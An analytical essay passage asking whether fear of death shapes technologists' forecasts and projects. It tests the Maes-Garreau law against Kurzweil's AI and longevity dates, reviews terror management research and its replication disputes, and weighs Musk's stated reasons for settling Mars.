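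Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired, turned the suspicion into a general law in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007). He defined the point as the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. His law is that most of the favourable predictions people make about future technology will be for dates no later than that point. He named it after Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab and Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed people predicting that the technologies they hoped for would arrive within their own lifetimes.

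For a talk in 1993, Maes found everyone she could who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers, and plotted the dates they gave against the years in which they would turn seventy. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who later described the talk in a book, recalled that the two years matched for every one of them. Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data. Kelly collected a new set of predictions, about the Singularity, and found that half of them fell within the predictor's lifetime. He took this as support for the pattern, but half is not very impressive because he had assumed that everyone would live to 100.

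Kelly's wording is also looser than Maes's finding, since it covers any date within the predictor's lifetime, while the dates she found fell right at the end. Dates at the end of life are a better test of wishful thinking, because a thirty-year-old who predicts a breakthrough in twenty years can expect to live to see it anyway.

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) tested the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people tend to predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They had 95 predictions, made from 1950 onwards, of when AI would match human abilities. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint when someone had given a range. For 55 of the predictions, he and Sotala could estimate how long the predictor would live. Only 12 of those 55, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. Armstrong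 and Sotala concluded that the evidence did not support the law.

Some predictions would fall in that band by chance. If the predicted dates were spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it, an eleven-year band in the middle would contain 18 percent of them, which is close to the 22 percent that Armstrong and Sotala found.

Sotala separately tested the weaker version, assuming that people live to 80. Of 65 predictions, 31 fell within the predictor's lifetime and 34 outside it. When he kept only the earliest prediction from each person, 19 fell inside and 27 outside, so the claim that most fall inside was wrong as well. For 37 people he also listed the gap between the forecast and the expected death. Seven had placed AI in the ten years before their expected death, two in the same year, and five in the ten years afterwards. That slightly favours the law,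 but a difference of two people is too small to be good evidence for it.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a third check, the correlation between people's age and how long they predict they will have to wait. Someone who always expects rescue at 80 will predict a wait of 40 years at age 40 and 10 years at age 70. Across many such people, the correlation would be close to −1, while 0 would mean no linear relation. In the dataset it was −0.017, which, when squared, means that about 0.03 percent of the variation in predicted waiting times was associated with age.

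All this counts against the law as a rule about forecasts of human-level AI. It is much weaker evidence about Kurzweil, because one forecaster might time his predictions to save himself even if most don't. The dataset is also small and old. With 55 predictions, a measured share of 22 percent is compatible with a true share of about 11 to 33 percent, and the data stop in 2012, before the AI boom.

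AI Impacts raises a more important doubt, which is that human-level AI would not by itself save anybody from dying, but mind uploading or a Singularity might. If wanting to live biases people's forecasts, the bias should be stronger in forecasts of uploading or a Singularity. Maes didn't keep the data on those forecasts.

Forecasters could also arrive at a conveniently near date without fearing death. Kelly himself suggests that people find it hard to picture a world they won't be alive in, so they set their predictions within their lifetimes. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters particularly favour dates 16 to 25 years away, which accounted for 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 by non-experts. They discuss one possible explanation, that such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too far off to be proved wrong during the forecaster's career.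 They call the evidence for this weak, at least among the experts. Kurzweil's 2005 prediction that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029 was 24 years ahead, so it fits that pattern at least as well as it fits the fear of death.

### Kurzweil's own dates

Kurzweil's two most famous dates are 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity. Whether they fall just inside his lifetime depends on how long one assumes he will live. An American life table cited in 24 Канал's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо* gives a man of 61 another 21.04 years on average. Kurzweil was 61 in 2009, so by that average he would live to about 82, in 2030. The lifespans that Maes, Sotala and Kelly used lead to quite different answers.

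| Assumed age at death | Year for Kurzweil | 2029 would come | 2045 would come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (Maes) | 2018 | 11 years after his death | 27 years after |
| 80 (Sotala) | 2028 | 1 year after | 17 years after |
| 82 (life table, from age 61) | 2030 | 1 year before | 15 years after |
| 100 (Kelly) | 2048 | 19 years before | 3 years before |

Kurzweil's 2029 date fits the law if a critic takes his lifespan from the life table, and his 2045 date fits if the critic assumes he will live to 100. No single lifespan puts both dates just before his death. A critic who can choose the lifespan after seeing the forecast will easily find a match, so the match proves very little.

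A third date matters more to a man who hopes to survive, the date of longevity escape velocity, when medicine starts adding at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. If Kurzweil reached it in reasonable health, he wouldn't need unusual luck to be alive in 2045. Wishful thinking should therefore be easiest to detect in this forecast, and he has been making versions of it for long enough to compare them.

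In 2009 Kurzweil told Kushner that the "tipping point" was 15 years away and that he expected to be biologically 40 by then. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, says that the rejuvenation does not seem to have worked out and that Kurzweil declined to be interviewed. In 2016 he predicted that from 2029 life expectancy would rise by a year every year, according to 이's *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려* (2026). He repeated 2029 in interviews in March 2024, but the book he published that summer gives 2030, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024). At a conference in San Francisco in April 2026, he said 2032.

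| When he said it | Date for the threshold | Years ahead | His age at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | about 2024 | 15 | 76 |
| 2016 | 2029 | 13 | 81 |
| March 2024 | 2029 | 5 | 81 |
| 2024 (book) | 2030 | 6 | 82 |
| April 2026 | 2032 | 6 | 84 |

The 2009 statement is looser than the others because Kurzweil spoke of gaining the means to re-engineer biology and did not mention a yearly gain in life expectancy. Allowing for that, the threshold has come only nine years closer in 17 years. At that rate, it would arrive in about 2037, when he would be 89.

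The death-aversion hypothesis predicts that Kurzweil's date will keep moving later but stay within his expected lifetime. Men who have already reached 78, as he has, live past 82 on average, so 2032 probably still falls within his life expectancy. But an over-optimistic forecaster with no fear of death would also postpone his dates a few years at a time. To tell the two explanations apart, one has to look at what Kurzweil predicts when his life isn't at stake.

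His predictions there tend to be early too. He expected that by 2009 cars would drive themselves with the help of sensors in the highways, speech recognition would be widely used, and a top supercomputer would run at 20 petaflops, or 20 quadrillion operations a second. When Lyons checked, the fastest machine had only just passed one petaflop. Kurzweil answered that IBM was already building a 20-petaflop machine for 2012, which would make his prediction three years early. One famous prediction was slightly late. In 1990 he said that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997.

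None of those machines would have kept him alive. The simplest explanation of his record is that he expects most technology, including medicine, to arrive earlier than it does. A critic could answer that the wish to live made him believe in rapid progress generally, but then it is hard to say what forecast of his would count as evidence against that motive.

### Judging the forecasts without the motive

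After a screening of *Transcendent Man* in New York, Kurzweil said that he had written a 150-page review of his predictions and found about 86 percent of them correct. Scientific American's reviewer had checked separately and came to "a rather different assessment". Newsweek graded some of the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's late-1990s book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and marked three true and more than three false.

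His letter to the magazine shows why the scores differ so much. He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and Newsweek marked this false. Kurzweil counted it as true because people carried devices in their shirt pockets and wore iPods as pins. That is a stretch, because a phone in a pocket is not embedded in a shirt. He had also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counted music players and cameras as computers. That is fairly persuasive, since his full prediction was about devices that make calls, access the web and give directions. He admitted that deaf people were not yet commonly using portable machines to turn speech into text, but thought a suitable product was close.

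Kurzweil often predicts the direction of change correctly but is less reliable about the year. The year matters most in predictions about longevity, at least to someone who, like Kurzweil, is 78.

His main argument for early dates is the exponential growth of information technology, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. Exponential gains look negligible for a long time and then become enormous. His best example is the Human Genome Project. Researchers sequenced one ten-thousandth of the genome in 1990 and had finished only 1 percent after seven years, which looked like failure with the 15-year deadline half gone. But the pace was doubling every year, and seven more doublings take 1 percent past 100. The researchers completed the project in 2003.

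The example also shows a weakness in the argument. In the article that questioned Kurzweil's sincerity, Horgan pointed out that ten years after the first draft of the genome, medicine had seen little of the promised benefit, and that geneticists and neuroscientists had mainly discovered how much more complicated everything was. Reading DNA has a known end and its progress is easy to measure, but nobody has a comparable measure of how much of ageing remains to be solved, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

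The 2032 forecast would also require a very sharp change. Kurzweil says medicine now gives people back about four months for every year they live. S. Jay Olshansky, an emeritus professor of epidemiology, has dismissed longevity escape velocity as a kind of voodoo demography. He and his colleagues studied mortality from 1990 to 2019 and found slower progress than Kurzweil describes. Life expectancy in Hong Kong and eight long-lived countries rose by an average of 6.5 years over that period, 24 Канал reports, or less than three months a year, and the rise was mostly slowing.

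Kurzweil's threshold is a little easier to reach than it sounds. In the American life table, a man's expected remaining years fall from 21.79 at age 60 to 21.04 at 61. He loses nine months instead of twelve because surviving the year raises the age he can expect to reach. Medical progress would therefore have to add only nine months a year to keep his remaining time constant. Even so, progress would have to be more than three times as fast by 2032 as it was between 1990 and 2019.

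Kurzweil thinks AI can bring this about. In The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?*, he describes computers that generate millions of possible treatments for every problem and test them all, with trials on simulated humans by 2030. He also likes to cite the Covid vaccine, which he says took two days to create and ten months to develop. If so, nearly all of the ten months went to other work, mainly testing the vaccine in people and learning to produce it. Faster design would have saved little time, so his forecast depends heavily on the simulated humans.

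Testing a treatment for ageing would take far longer than testing a vaccine. To prove that a drug adds twenty years to people's lives, researchers have to wait to see whether patients live that much longer, and preventing one disease isn't enough if they soon die of another. Most current work on reversing ageing consists of cell studies, animal trials and early human research, often on one particular disease, according to Ynetnews' *By 2032, we will defeat aging*. It would be surprising if anyone could confirm by 2032 that the threshold had been reached.

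Kurzweil's forecast for AI has been more consistent. At the San Francisco conference he said that artificial general intelligence would certainly arrive by 2029 at the latest, the same year he gave in 2005 for a machine passing the Turing test, which requires a computer to pass for a person in conversation. A critic could fairly find it telling that the AI date has stayed the same while the longevity date, on which his survival depends, has slipped. However, 2024 has already passed, while the AI date has not yet arrived.

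### Hofstadter changes his mind

In 2007 Hofstadter was glad that AI still had a very long way to go, but by June 2023 he no longer believed that it did. He said in a podcast interview that he had expected machines to need hundreds of years to come anywhere near a human mind. He now thought they might very soon be far more intelligent than people, and some of his most basic beliefs about the world were collapsing. Part of him thought it would take five years, part of him thought twenty, and part of him had no idea. He found the prospect terrifying, thought about it practically all the time, and was more depressed than he had been for a very long while.

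Two years later, in Horgan (2025), *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, Hofstadter said he was still very frightened. He called a Singularity "very possible" but would not give a date. He recalled an essay from about 1993, titled "Who will be we, in 2493?", on whether humanity's artificial successors would count as "us". A few years later he changed the year in the title to 2093, and in 2025 he was wondering whether to make it 2033.

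Hofstadter's change of mind about machine intelligence does not show that Kurzweil was right about everything else they had disagreed on. Copying a particular person's brain and halting ageing are different problems, and the objections to the 2032 date are as strong as before. Hofstadter's fear that AI might reach the point Kurzweil set for 2029 also does not show that it has.

In 2007, Hofstadter said that desperate hope was clouding Kurzweil's view of how fast technology would move. He has since come most of the way to Kurzweil's view on AI, though with dread rather than hope. He changed his mind by watching what machines could do, from the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov to ChatGPT and GPT-4, and whether Kurzweil feared death played no part in it.

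## What experiments and surveys show about fear of death

Psychologists have tested students and online volunteers to see whether fear of death makes people in general favour life extension or mind uploading, a question Kurzweil's case can't settle. Most of these psychologists work from terror management theory, which goes back to *The Denial of Death* (1973) by the anthropologist Ernest Becker.

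Becker argued that people know they will die and that much of culture exists to make this knowledge bearable. He thought people feel that their lives count when they attach themselves to something they expect to outlast them, such as a religion or a nation. In 1986 Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon turned the idea into a psychological theory. Its supporters distinguish literal immortality, or continuing to live, from symbolic immortality, or living on through children, achievements or a group. Vail, Kosloff and colleagues (2012) argue that religion's promise of literal immortality is a major reason for its lasting appeal. Life extension and mind uploading promise something similar without requiring belief in a god.

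The philosopher Thomas Metzinger applied the same reasoning to technologists in a Financial Times article, *Silicon Valley is selling an ancient dream of immortality* (Metzinger 2017). He called transhumanism and the evangelism of Silicon Valley "merely the latest forms of culturally evolved self-deception", and named Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist who regards ageing as an engineering problem. Metzinger cited no experiments, though some exist.

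### The standard experiment

The experimenter first hides the study's purpose, usually by saying that it is about personality or reading habits. Half the participants, chosen at random, then answer two questions, one about the emotions that the thought of their own death arouses and one about what they think will happen "as you physically die and once you are physically dead". The rest answer similar questions about something else, often dental pain.

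Next, all participants spend a few minutes on an unrelated task, such as a mood questionnaire. Terror management theorists include this delay because they think people suppress thoughts of death at first and react to them only later. Finally, the experimenter measures an attitude. In the classic version, American participants read one essay that praises the United States and one that criticises it, then rate the writer of each. If the participants who wrote about death favour the pro-American writer more strongly than the others do, the reminder of death probably caused the difference, because participants were assigned to the groups at random. Researchers call this reaction worldview defence.

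Some experiments measure thoughts of death instead of attitudes. Participants fill in the missing letters of words such as COFF_ _, which could become "coffee" or "coffin". The more often they choose the death-related word, the more easily thoughts of death presumably come to mind.

### Life extension after a reminder of death

*Mortality salience, religiosity, and indefinite life extension* (Pyszczynski, Greenberg and colleagues, 2017) is the most direct test of the death-aversion hypothesis. It tested the effects of a reminder of death and of an essay arguing that medicine could plausibly extend life indefinitely. Among less religious participants, either one lowered belief in an afterlife and raised support for life extension. The fall in belief statistically accounted for the rise in support, which is consistent with people turning to medicine when they lose hope of an afterlife. But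 the experimenters randomly assigned the reminder, not the loss of belief, so it is less certain that belief fell before support rose than that the reminder had an effect.

Vail and three co-authors studied only atheists in *Natural but not supernatural literal immortality affirmation*. In the second of their two experiments, 360 people received material about either an afterlife or medical life extension, and were then reminded of either death or another topic. The reminder of death made them defend their secular worldview more strongly if the material had been about an afterlife, but not if it had been about medical life extension. Perhaps the prospect of a longer life had already reassured them.

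If life extension is reassuring, reading about it should also reduce thoughts of death. Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues tested this in *Afterlife Beliefs, Life Extension and Gender* (2024) with 110 American undergraduates, whose average age was under 19. All of them wrote about their own death. Each then read an article supporting indefinite life extension, one supporting consciousness after death, or, as a neutral comparison, one about teleportation. After a further delay, they completed word fragments, six of which could become death-related words.

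| Article | Death-related words, men (of 6) | Death-related words, women (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Life extension | 1.58 | 2.36 |
| Afterlife | 2.65 | 1.97 |
| Teleportation | 2.13 | 2.13 |

The abstract reports that reading about life extension significantly reduced men's thoughts of death compared with the control condition. In the results section, this holds only for the comparison with the afterlife article (p = 0.006). The difference from the neutral article, which was about teleportation, could easily be chance (p = 0.206). About half of the gap between the life extension and afterlife groups exists because men who read about the afterlife produced more death-related words than the neutral group. The experiment included only 34 men, about 11 per article. Religiosity made no difference, although Lifshin and colleagues had predicted it would.

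Even a clear result would have shown only that the idea of life extension comforts people once they are thinking about death. That may be a reason to like the idea, but it isn't evidence that people adopted it for comfort.

Surveys consistently find that men support life extension more than women do, and that religious people support it less than others. Lifshin and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the sexes to women being more religious and men being more invested in science. Male, secular technologists would therefore be more likely than most people to favour life extension even if they feared death no more than anyone else.

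### Many Labs 4 and the dispute over it

These experiments all rely on the death reminder, and the largest attempt to reproduce its best-known effect failed. *Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, reports how 21 American laboratories repeated a 1994 study in which people who had thought about their own death preferred a pro-American writer. To test whether expert involvement helps a replication succeed, the organisers had about half of the laboratories design their own version without expert advice. The rest followed a procedure that the organisers had worked out with several of the original authors and other specialists. Neither group of laboratories found the effect.

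Across more than 2,000 participants, the difference between people who had thought about death and people who had not was 0.07 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average.) The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.17, so the data are compatible with a small effect or none. A 2010 meta-analysis had found an average effect of 0.82 in the published literature.

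Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski objected that the organisers had departed from their published plan. The critics read the plan as requiring at least 40 people in each condition at each laboratory, and they found a significant effect when they dropped the laboratories that fell short. Pyszczynski helped found the theory and so had an interest in defending it, but anyone can check the critics' reading against the plan.

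Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, reanalysed the data under 45 different rules for which participants to include. They calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Here, a factor above 1 favours no effect, and one below 1 favours a positive effect of the same size in every laboratory. The table gives some of their results.

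| Data included | Participants | Labs | Estimated effect (approx. standard deviations) | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' main selection | 1,544 | 17 | 0.02 | 5.35 |
| Critics' selection | 699 | 7 | 0.08 | 2.16 |
| Critics' selection, only white, US-born participants who identify strongly as American | 225 | 7 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Hoogeveen and colleagues' broadest selection | 2,211 | 21 | 0.01 | 10.33 |

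The critics may be right about the plan, but their strictest selection only slightly favours an effect, and it keeps only about a tenth of the participants, too few to settle whether the effect exists. Of the 45 selections, just two supported an effect overall, by factors of only 1.5 and 1.7.

The timing is harder to dismiss because the laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's election, and at least one original author said they would not have run a study of American patriotism then. That could explain why this measure failed, but not why others did elsewhere. Sætrevik and Sjåstad's *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* found no effect on national patriotism among 101 Norwegians, and its second experiment, with 784 Americans, also failed to replicate mortality salience effects. Treger, Benau and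 Timko's *Not so terrifying after all* (2023) pooled the results of their own replications and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero.

One part of the procedure does work, in that writing about death makes people think of death slightly more. *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) used data from about 3,400 students, collected through 22 laboratories in 11 countries. Students who wrote about death completed an average of 0.17 more death-related words, out of a possible six, than those who wrote about dental pain. The effect was stronger without a delay, whereas most terror management theorists expect it to be stronger after one. Data collection began in spring 2020, so the pandemic may also have reminded the dental-pain group of death.

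Rife and colleagues suggest that the ten-minute laboratory writing task may not make people think about death enough to change their attitudes. If so, the failed replications are weak evidence about stronger and more lasting fears, such as those that might follow losing a father at 22. The failures remove some of the experimental support for the death-aversion hypothesis but don't show that it is false.

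### How large the effect might be

Reviews of the whole literature have not settled the disagreement. In *Managing the Terror of Publication Bias* (2025), Chen and colleagues examined between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis. Journals tend to publish successful experiments and reject failed ones, which makes the average published effect too large. Chen and colleagues tried several statistical corrections for this bias and got different results. They concluded that some of the effects are real but many individual findings may be spurious. They recommended that future replications assume a correlation of 0.18, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations between the groups.

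The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack thinks even this is too high. In *Managing the Terror of Meta-Analyses*, a post on his blog Replication Index, he alleges that the reviewers entered some F statistics as if they were t statistics. When an experiment compares two groups, F is the square of t, so a t of 3 would be entered as 9. Using what he considers the correctly coded data, he estimates an average effect of 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations and recommends abandoning the research programme. His post is not peer-reviewed, and he is defending a statistical method he helped develop. But the reviewers shared their data, so other statisticians can check his claim about the coding.

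Small effects require large experiments to detect. An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.36 standard deviations requires about 120 people in each group, while a difference of 0.12 requires about 1,100. Lifshin and colleagues' comparisons among men, with about 11 in each group, could reliably detect only a very large effect. The finding that death reminders increase support for life extension among the less religious needs a large replication before critics can rely on it.

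### Who approves of mind uploading

Surveys measure people's existing fear of death and ask what they think of a technology. Michael Laakasuo's group has done much of this work on mind uploading. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and Francis, 2023) summarises earlier research as showing that people who fear death more are more likely to morally approve of uploading. This supports the death-aversion hypothesis without depending on the disputed writing task.

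Fear of death is one of several traits that predict approval of mind uploading. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology*, by Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, found that people more familiar with science fiction tended to approve of it, while people more sensitive to sexual disgust or more concerned with moral purity tended to condemn it. Religious Americans approved less than other Americans, but the researchers found no such pattern in Finland. Older people condemned uploading more than younger people did, according to a passage quoted in *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

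The age difference fits poorly with the simplest version of the death-aversion hypothesis. If being close to death made people want to escape it, older people should be the most interested in doing so. They may be less interested because they fear death less, or because they grew up with less science fiction. A survey taken at one time can't easily separate these explanations. It also can't show whether fear of death leads people to approve of uploading, or whether thinking death might be avoidable makes people fear it more.

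In *The dark path to eternal life*, the same group (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021) found that Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends, predicts approval of mind uploading. They concluded that people with antisocial personalities might adopt the technology disproportionately. A critic could use this against anyone who wants to be uploaded, and a supporter could answer that the critics are squeamish about sex, but neither would have learned anything about a particular person's reasons.

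Approving of uploading is also different from wanting it for oneself, let alone spending a career on it. Surveys about uploading are a poor guide to why people sign up for cryonics, because customers have to arrange it while they are alive and trust strangers to look after their bodies for decades. People may like the idea of a longer life and still refuse to do that.

### From averages to one founder

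Even a well-established average effect would be weak evidence about any one individual. Suppose a death reminder raises support for life extension by 0.36 standard deviations and scores follow a normal distribution. A randomly chosen person from the reminded group would then be more supportive than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the reminder had no effect. With the effect of 0.07 from Many Labs 4, the figure would be 52 percent.

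The participants also differ from the people whose motives critics question. A student gives up nothing by supporting life extension in a questionnaire, but a founder may spend years and a fortune on it. Nearly everyone fears death at some time, and very few people start longevity companies, so fear can't be the whole explanation even for a founder who feels it strongly. Talent, money and a belief that the problem can be solved must matter too. Kurzweil's remarks about his own dread of death are better evidence about him than any of these experiments.

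### The pro-ageing trance

Advocates of life extension have applied the same diagnosis to people who accept ageing. De Grey calls this common acceptance a "pro-aging trance". In *Ending Aging* (2007), written with Michael Rae, he argues that putting ageing out of one's mind makes sense as long as nobody can do anything about it. People then protect their peace of mind by calling ageing natural or even beneficial, and they accept arguments for it that they would reject if they were made about another cause of suffering. He thinks the habit becomes dangerous once treatment is possible, because it discourages the research.

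Bostrom makes a similar case in "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005), in which ageing is represented by a dragon that demands thousands of human lives every day. Nobody can defeat it. Over the centuries people organise efficient deliveries of victims, and respected thinkers explain that being eaten gives life its meaning. When engineers propose a weapon, some of these thinkers object. The weapon kills the dragon, and the king regrets having delayed. The thinkers' claims represent the arguments people give for accepting ageing.

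Pyszczynski and colleagues found that less religious people supported life extension more after reading that it was plausible. This finding fits de Grey's account, in which people accept death only because they see no alternative. But people tend to favour any attractive project more after reading that it could succeed, so the same result could occur without the trance de Grey describes.

Terror management theory can support de Grey's diagnosis as easily as Metzinger's. People who hope that medicine will abolish ageing are seeking literal immortality, while people who accept death as part of nature can find symbolic immortality in a tradition that honours such acceptance, and gain self-esteem by living up to it. Metzinger extends his diagnosis to pious Catholics, good communists, complacent secular humanists and writers who hope to be read centuries after their death. He admires people who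 face death with intellectual honesty, but living by that value could also make someone feel their life was worthwhile.

A better experiment would still not show whether supporters or opponents of life extension are right. Suppose reminders of death made supporters more enthusiastic and opponents more attached to the natural lifespan. The theory's prediction would hold for both groups, but this would not show that either was mistaken. If only one group reacted, that would be evidence about how its members cope with the thought of death, but they might still have good arguments, for the same reasons that debunking arguments are limited in general.

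Both diagnoses also assume an answer to whether ageing can be defeated, which is a question for biologists that psychology can't settle. Metzinger says the evidence shows that everyone will eventually die, which makes hope look like denial. In Bostrom's fable, the weapon against the dragon works, so acceptance looks like a terrible mistake. If the weapon had failed, accepting the dragon would have been sensible. A treatment that slowed ageing by ten years would already complicate both diagnoses.

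## Elon Musk, Mars and the charge of pessimism

Elon Musk's critics often say he wants a city on Mars because he has given up on Earth, whereas Kurzweil's critics think he hopes for too much. Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 with Mars in mind. He wants the city to be self-sustaining, so that its people could carry on if ships from Earth stopped coming for any reason, including the end of Earth.

### Musk's reasons

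Musk has given the same two reasons for years. At an astronautical congress in Mexico in 2016, he said that people could either stay on Earth until something wiped them out or become a spacefaring civilisation. He added, "I do not have an immediate doomsday prophecy." He gave the other reason at the TED conference the following spring, saying that he wasn't trying to be anyone's saviour and was "just trying to think about the future and not be sad".

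Both reasons appear in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. The company wrote that settling other worlds would give humanity "species-level redundancy". City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions* quotes a passage that calls a single home planet a "single point of failure". But right after a line about dinosaurs, SpaceX wrote that it wanted to give people "a reason to look ahead with excitement".

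Musk's two reasons for going to Mars, to excite people and to create a backup for humanity, call for different work. A landing with good pictures might be enough to excite people, but a backup settlement has to make its own air, medicines and spare parts, and it needs enough people to do all the jobs. Musk said in 2016 that this would take about a million people and 40 to 100 years. If SpaceX ever has to choose between an early landing and slow work on self-sufficiency, its choice will be good evidence of which reason matters more. So far it has mostly worked on the rocket, which both goals require.

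Musk also gives a defensive reason for Neuralink. He expects AI to become far more capable than humans, and thinks a fast link between brain and computer might let people keep up. In 2020 he summed up the company's mission on Twitter as "If you can't beat em, join em".

Musk's other great worry is that people are having too few children. In 2022 he wrote that population collapse was a much bigger risk to civilisation than global warming, and that if there weren't enough people for Earth, there certainly wouldn't be enough for Mars. Low birth rates can do serious economic harm, but they would take a very long time to end humanity. If women everywhere had 1.5 children on average, instead of the 2.1 or so that keep a population level, each generation would be about 71 percent of the size of the last. Ten billion people would then take about 27 generations, or roughly 800 years, to dwindle to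 a million, which would leave centuries to respond.

### Fear or escape

The Economist made the charge of pessimism most directly in a 2016 editorial, "For life, not for an afterlife". It admired Musk's vision but thought his fear of extinction was claptrap. It argued that Earth will stay habitable for about a billion years, and that although a pandemic or a nuclear war might kill billions, extinction requires killing everybody. The editorial also objected on moral grounds, in a passage Anders Sandberg quotes in his post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre. It called trying to hide from extinction "ignoble" and said it is better for the best and brightest to share Earth's risks than to have a way to run from them.

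Others, like The Nation, say the rich simply want to get away. Adam Becker argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that Mars would be a hopeless refuge, with air too thin to breathe, heavy radiation and poisonous dust. He says Earth would be a better place to live even after an asteroid strike like the one that killed the dinosaurs. Distillations' *The Folly of the Martian Back-Up Plan* (2018) makes the same point about Earth after a total nuclear war.

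Becker's argument counts against the escape theory. If Mars is worse than a ruined Earth, a rich man who wanted to save himself would stay on Earth and build a bunker, as one of the investors Rushkoff met was doing. Sandberg expects Mars to attract risk-takers, who would live on a dangerous frontier cut off from the internet and the stock market. Musk's age also counts against the theory. He was born in 1971 and now says a Martian city would take more than twenty years, so he would be at least 75 before he could retire there. A critic could answer that Musk wants a refuge for his descendants, or that he has fooled himself about how pleasant Mars would be, but would need evidence for either claim.

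### Two meanings of pessimism

"Pessimism" can mean a forecast that disaster is likely, or a tendency to feel that nothing will turn out well or be worth the trouble. People often have one without the other. A cheerful doctor, for example, may give a patient a bad prognosis.

Buying insurance requires neither. A shipping line that fits lifeboats doesn't expect its ships to sink. Let *p* be the chance of a disaster, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of the loss that a precaution would prevent, and *C* the cost of the precaution, measured in the same terms as the loss. The precaution is worth taking when:

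*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a ship carrying 2,000 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sinking, and lifeboats would save half of them. The lifeboats then save one life on average, though they will probably never be used. If what could be lost is the whole future of humanity, the chance of disaster can be far smaller and the precaution may still be worth a great deal. A shipowner in despair would have less reason than others to buy lifeboats, because he would see less worth saving in the passengers' future.

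Musk said that he had no immediate doomsday prophecy. He does make gloomy forecasts about birth rates and about AI, which he has warned about for many years. His case for Mars doesn't depend on either forecast, since it requires only a small chance of some disaster over a long time.

The Economist could make the weaker claim that fear leads Musk to exaggerate *p* or to overlook how small *r* might be. That could be true, but checking it requires estimating *p* and *r*, and someone who has those estimates doesn't need to know how Musk feels.

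### Musk's record

Musk has told biographers and interviewers that he went through an existential crisis in his early teens. Reading Nietzsche and Schopenhauer didn't help, but he then found help in Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. He took from it that the hard part is knowing what to ask, and concluded that consciousness should spread and grow so that people can ask better questions. SpaceX's stated mission is similar, and includes understanding the universe and extending "the light of consciousness to the stars".

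Musk says that he lacked a purpose and found one. A critic might say that Mars fills a gap in his life, but his account fits his talk of excitement better than it fits fear or despair. However, he was recalling his past as an adult who already had a mission to explain, and people tend to make their pasts sound more orderly than they were.

Musk's actions in 2001 and 2002 are better evidence. He planned to pay to land a small greenhouse on Mars, hoping that pictures of green plants on red ground would win public support for a bigger NASA budget. He expected no profit. When he couldn't find a cheap enough rocket, even in Russia, he founded SpaceX and put in about $100 million, more than half of what he had made from the sale of PayPal. The company's first three launches failed, and its money had nearly run out when the fourth succeeded in 2008.

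That is strong evidence that he wanted people to go to Mars, since a man who only wanted to be richer had much safer investments available. It is weaker evidence of why he wanted this, and the greenhouse was meant to inspire people rather than to preserve them. His reported private remarks also fit his public ones. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in 2026 that Musk wanted $80 billion for Mars.

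Musk's predicted dates for reaching Mars have been unreliable. In 2018, according to Distillations, he promised a first crewed mission in 2024. Later he promised five uncrewed flights of Starship, SpaceX's new giant rocket, in 2026 and the first crews in 2028, according to *Musk Embraces the Moon*. By February 2026 the first flights were "about 5 to 7 years" away, about as far off as the first crewed mission had been in 2018. Tesla's own lawyers have defended his exaggerations as "corporate puffery", according to Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026). This record is a good reason to distrust his next date, but it is also evidence that he is not despairing by temperament, since he keeps expecting his projects to go better than they do.

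Mother Jones raises a more serious doubt about Musk's concern for humanity. In autumn 2026 he wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system, so the comparison implies that people have done their job once AI is running. Musk had used the same image in 2014 to express a fear, when he said he hoped humans were not just the bootloader for digital superintelligence.

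Mother Jones takes the new post to mean that AI would trample humanity on its way to the stars. Musk didn't go that far, and AI could spread while people lived on. But he called an outcome a success without mentioning whether any humans survive it, which is odd for someone who wants to back up the human species. The post also shows that SpaceX's mission is ambiguous, because machines, if conscious, might also extend "the light of consciousness". Still, Musk posts so often that a single post is weak evidence of a settled view.

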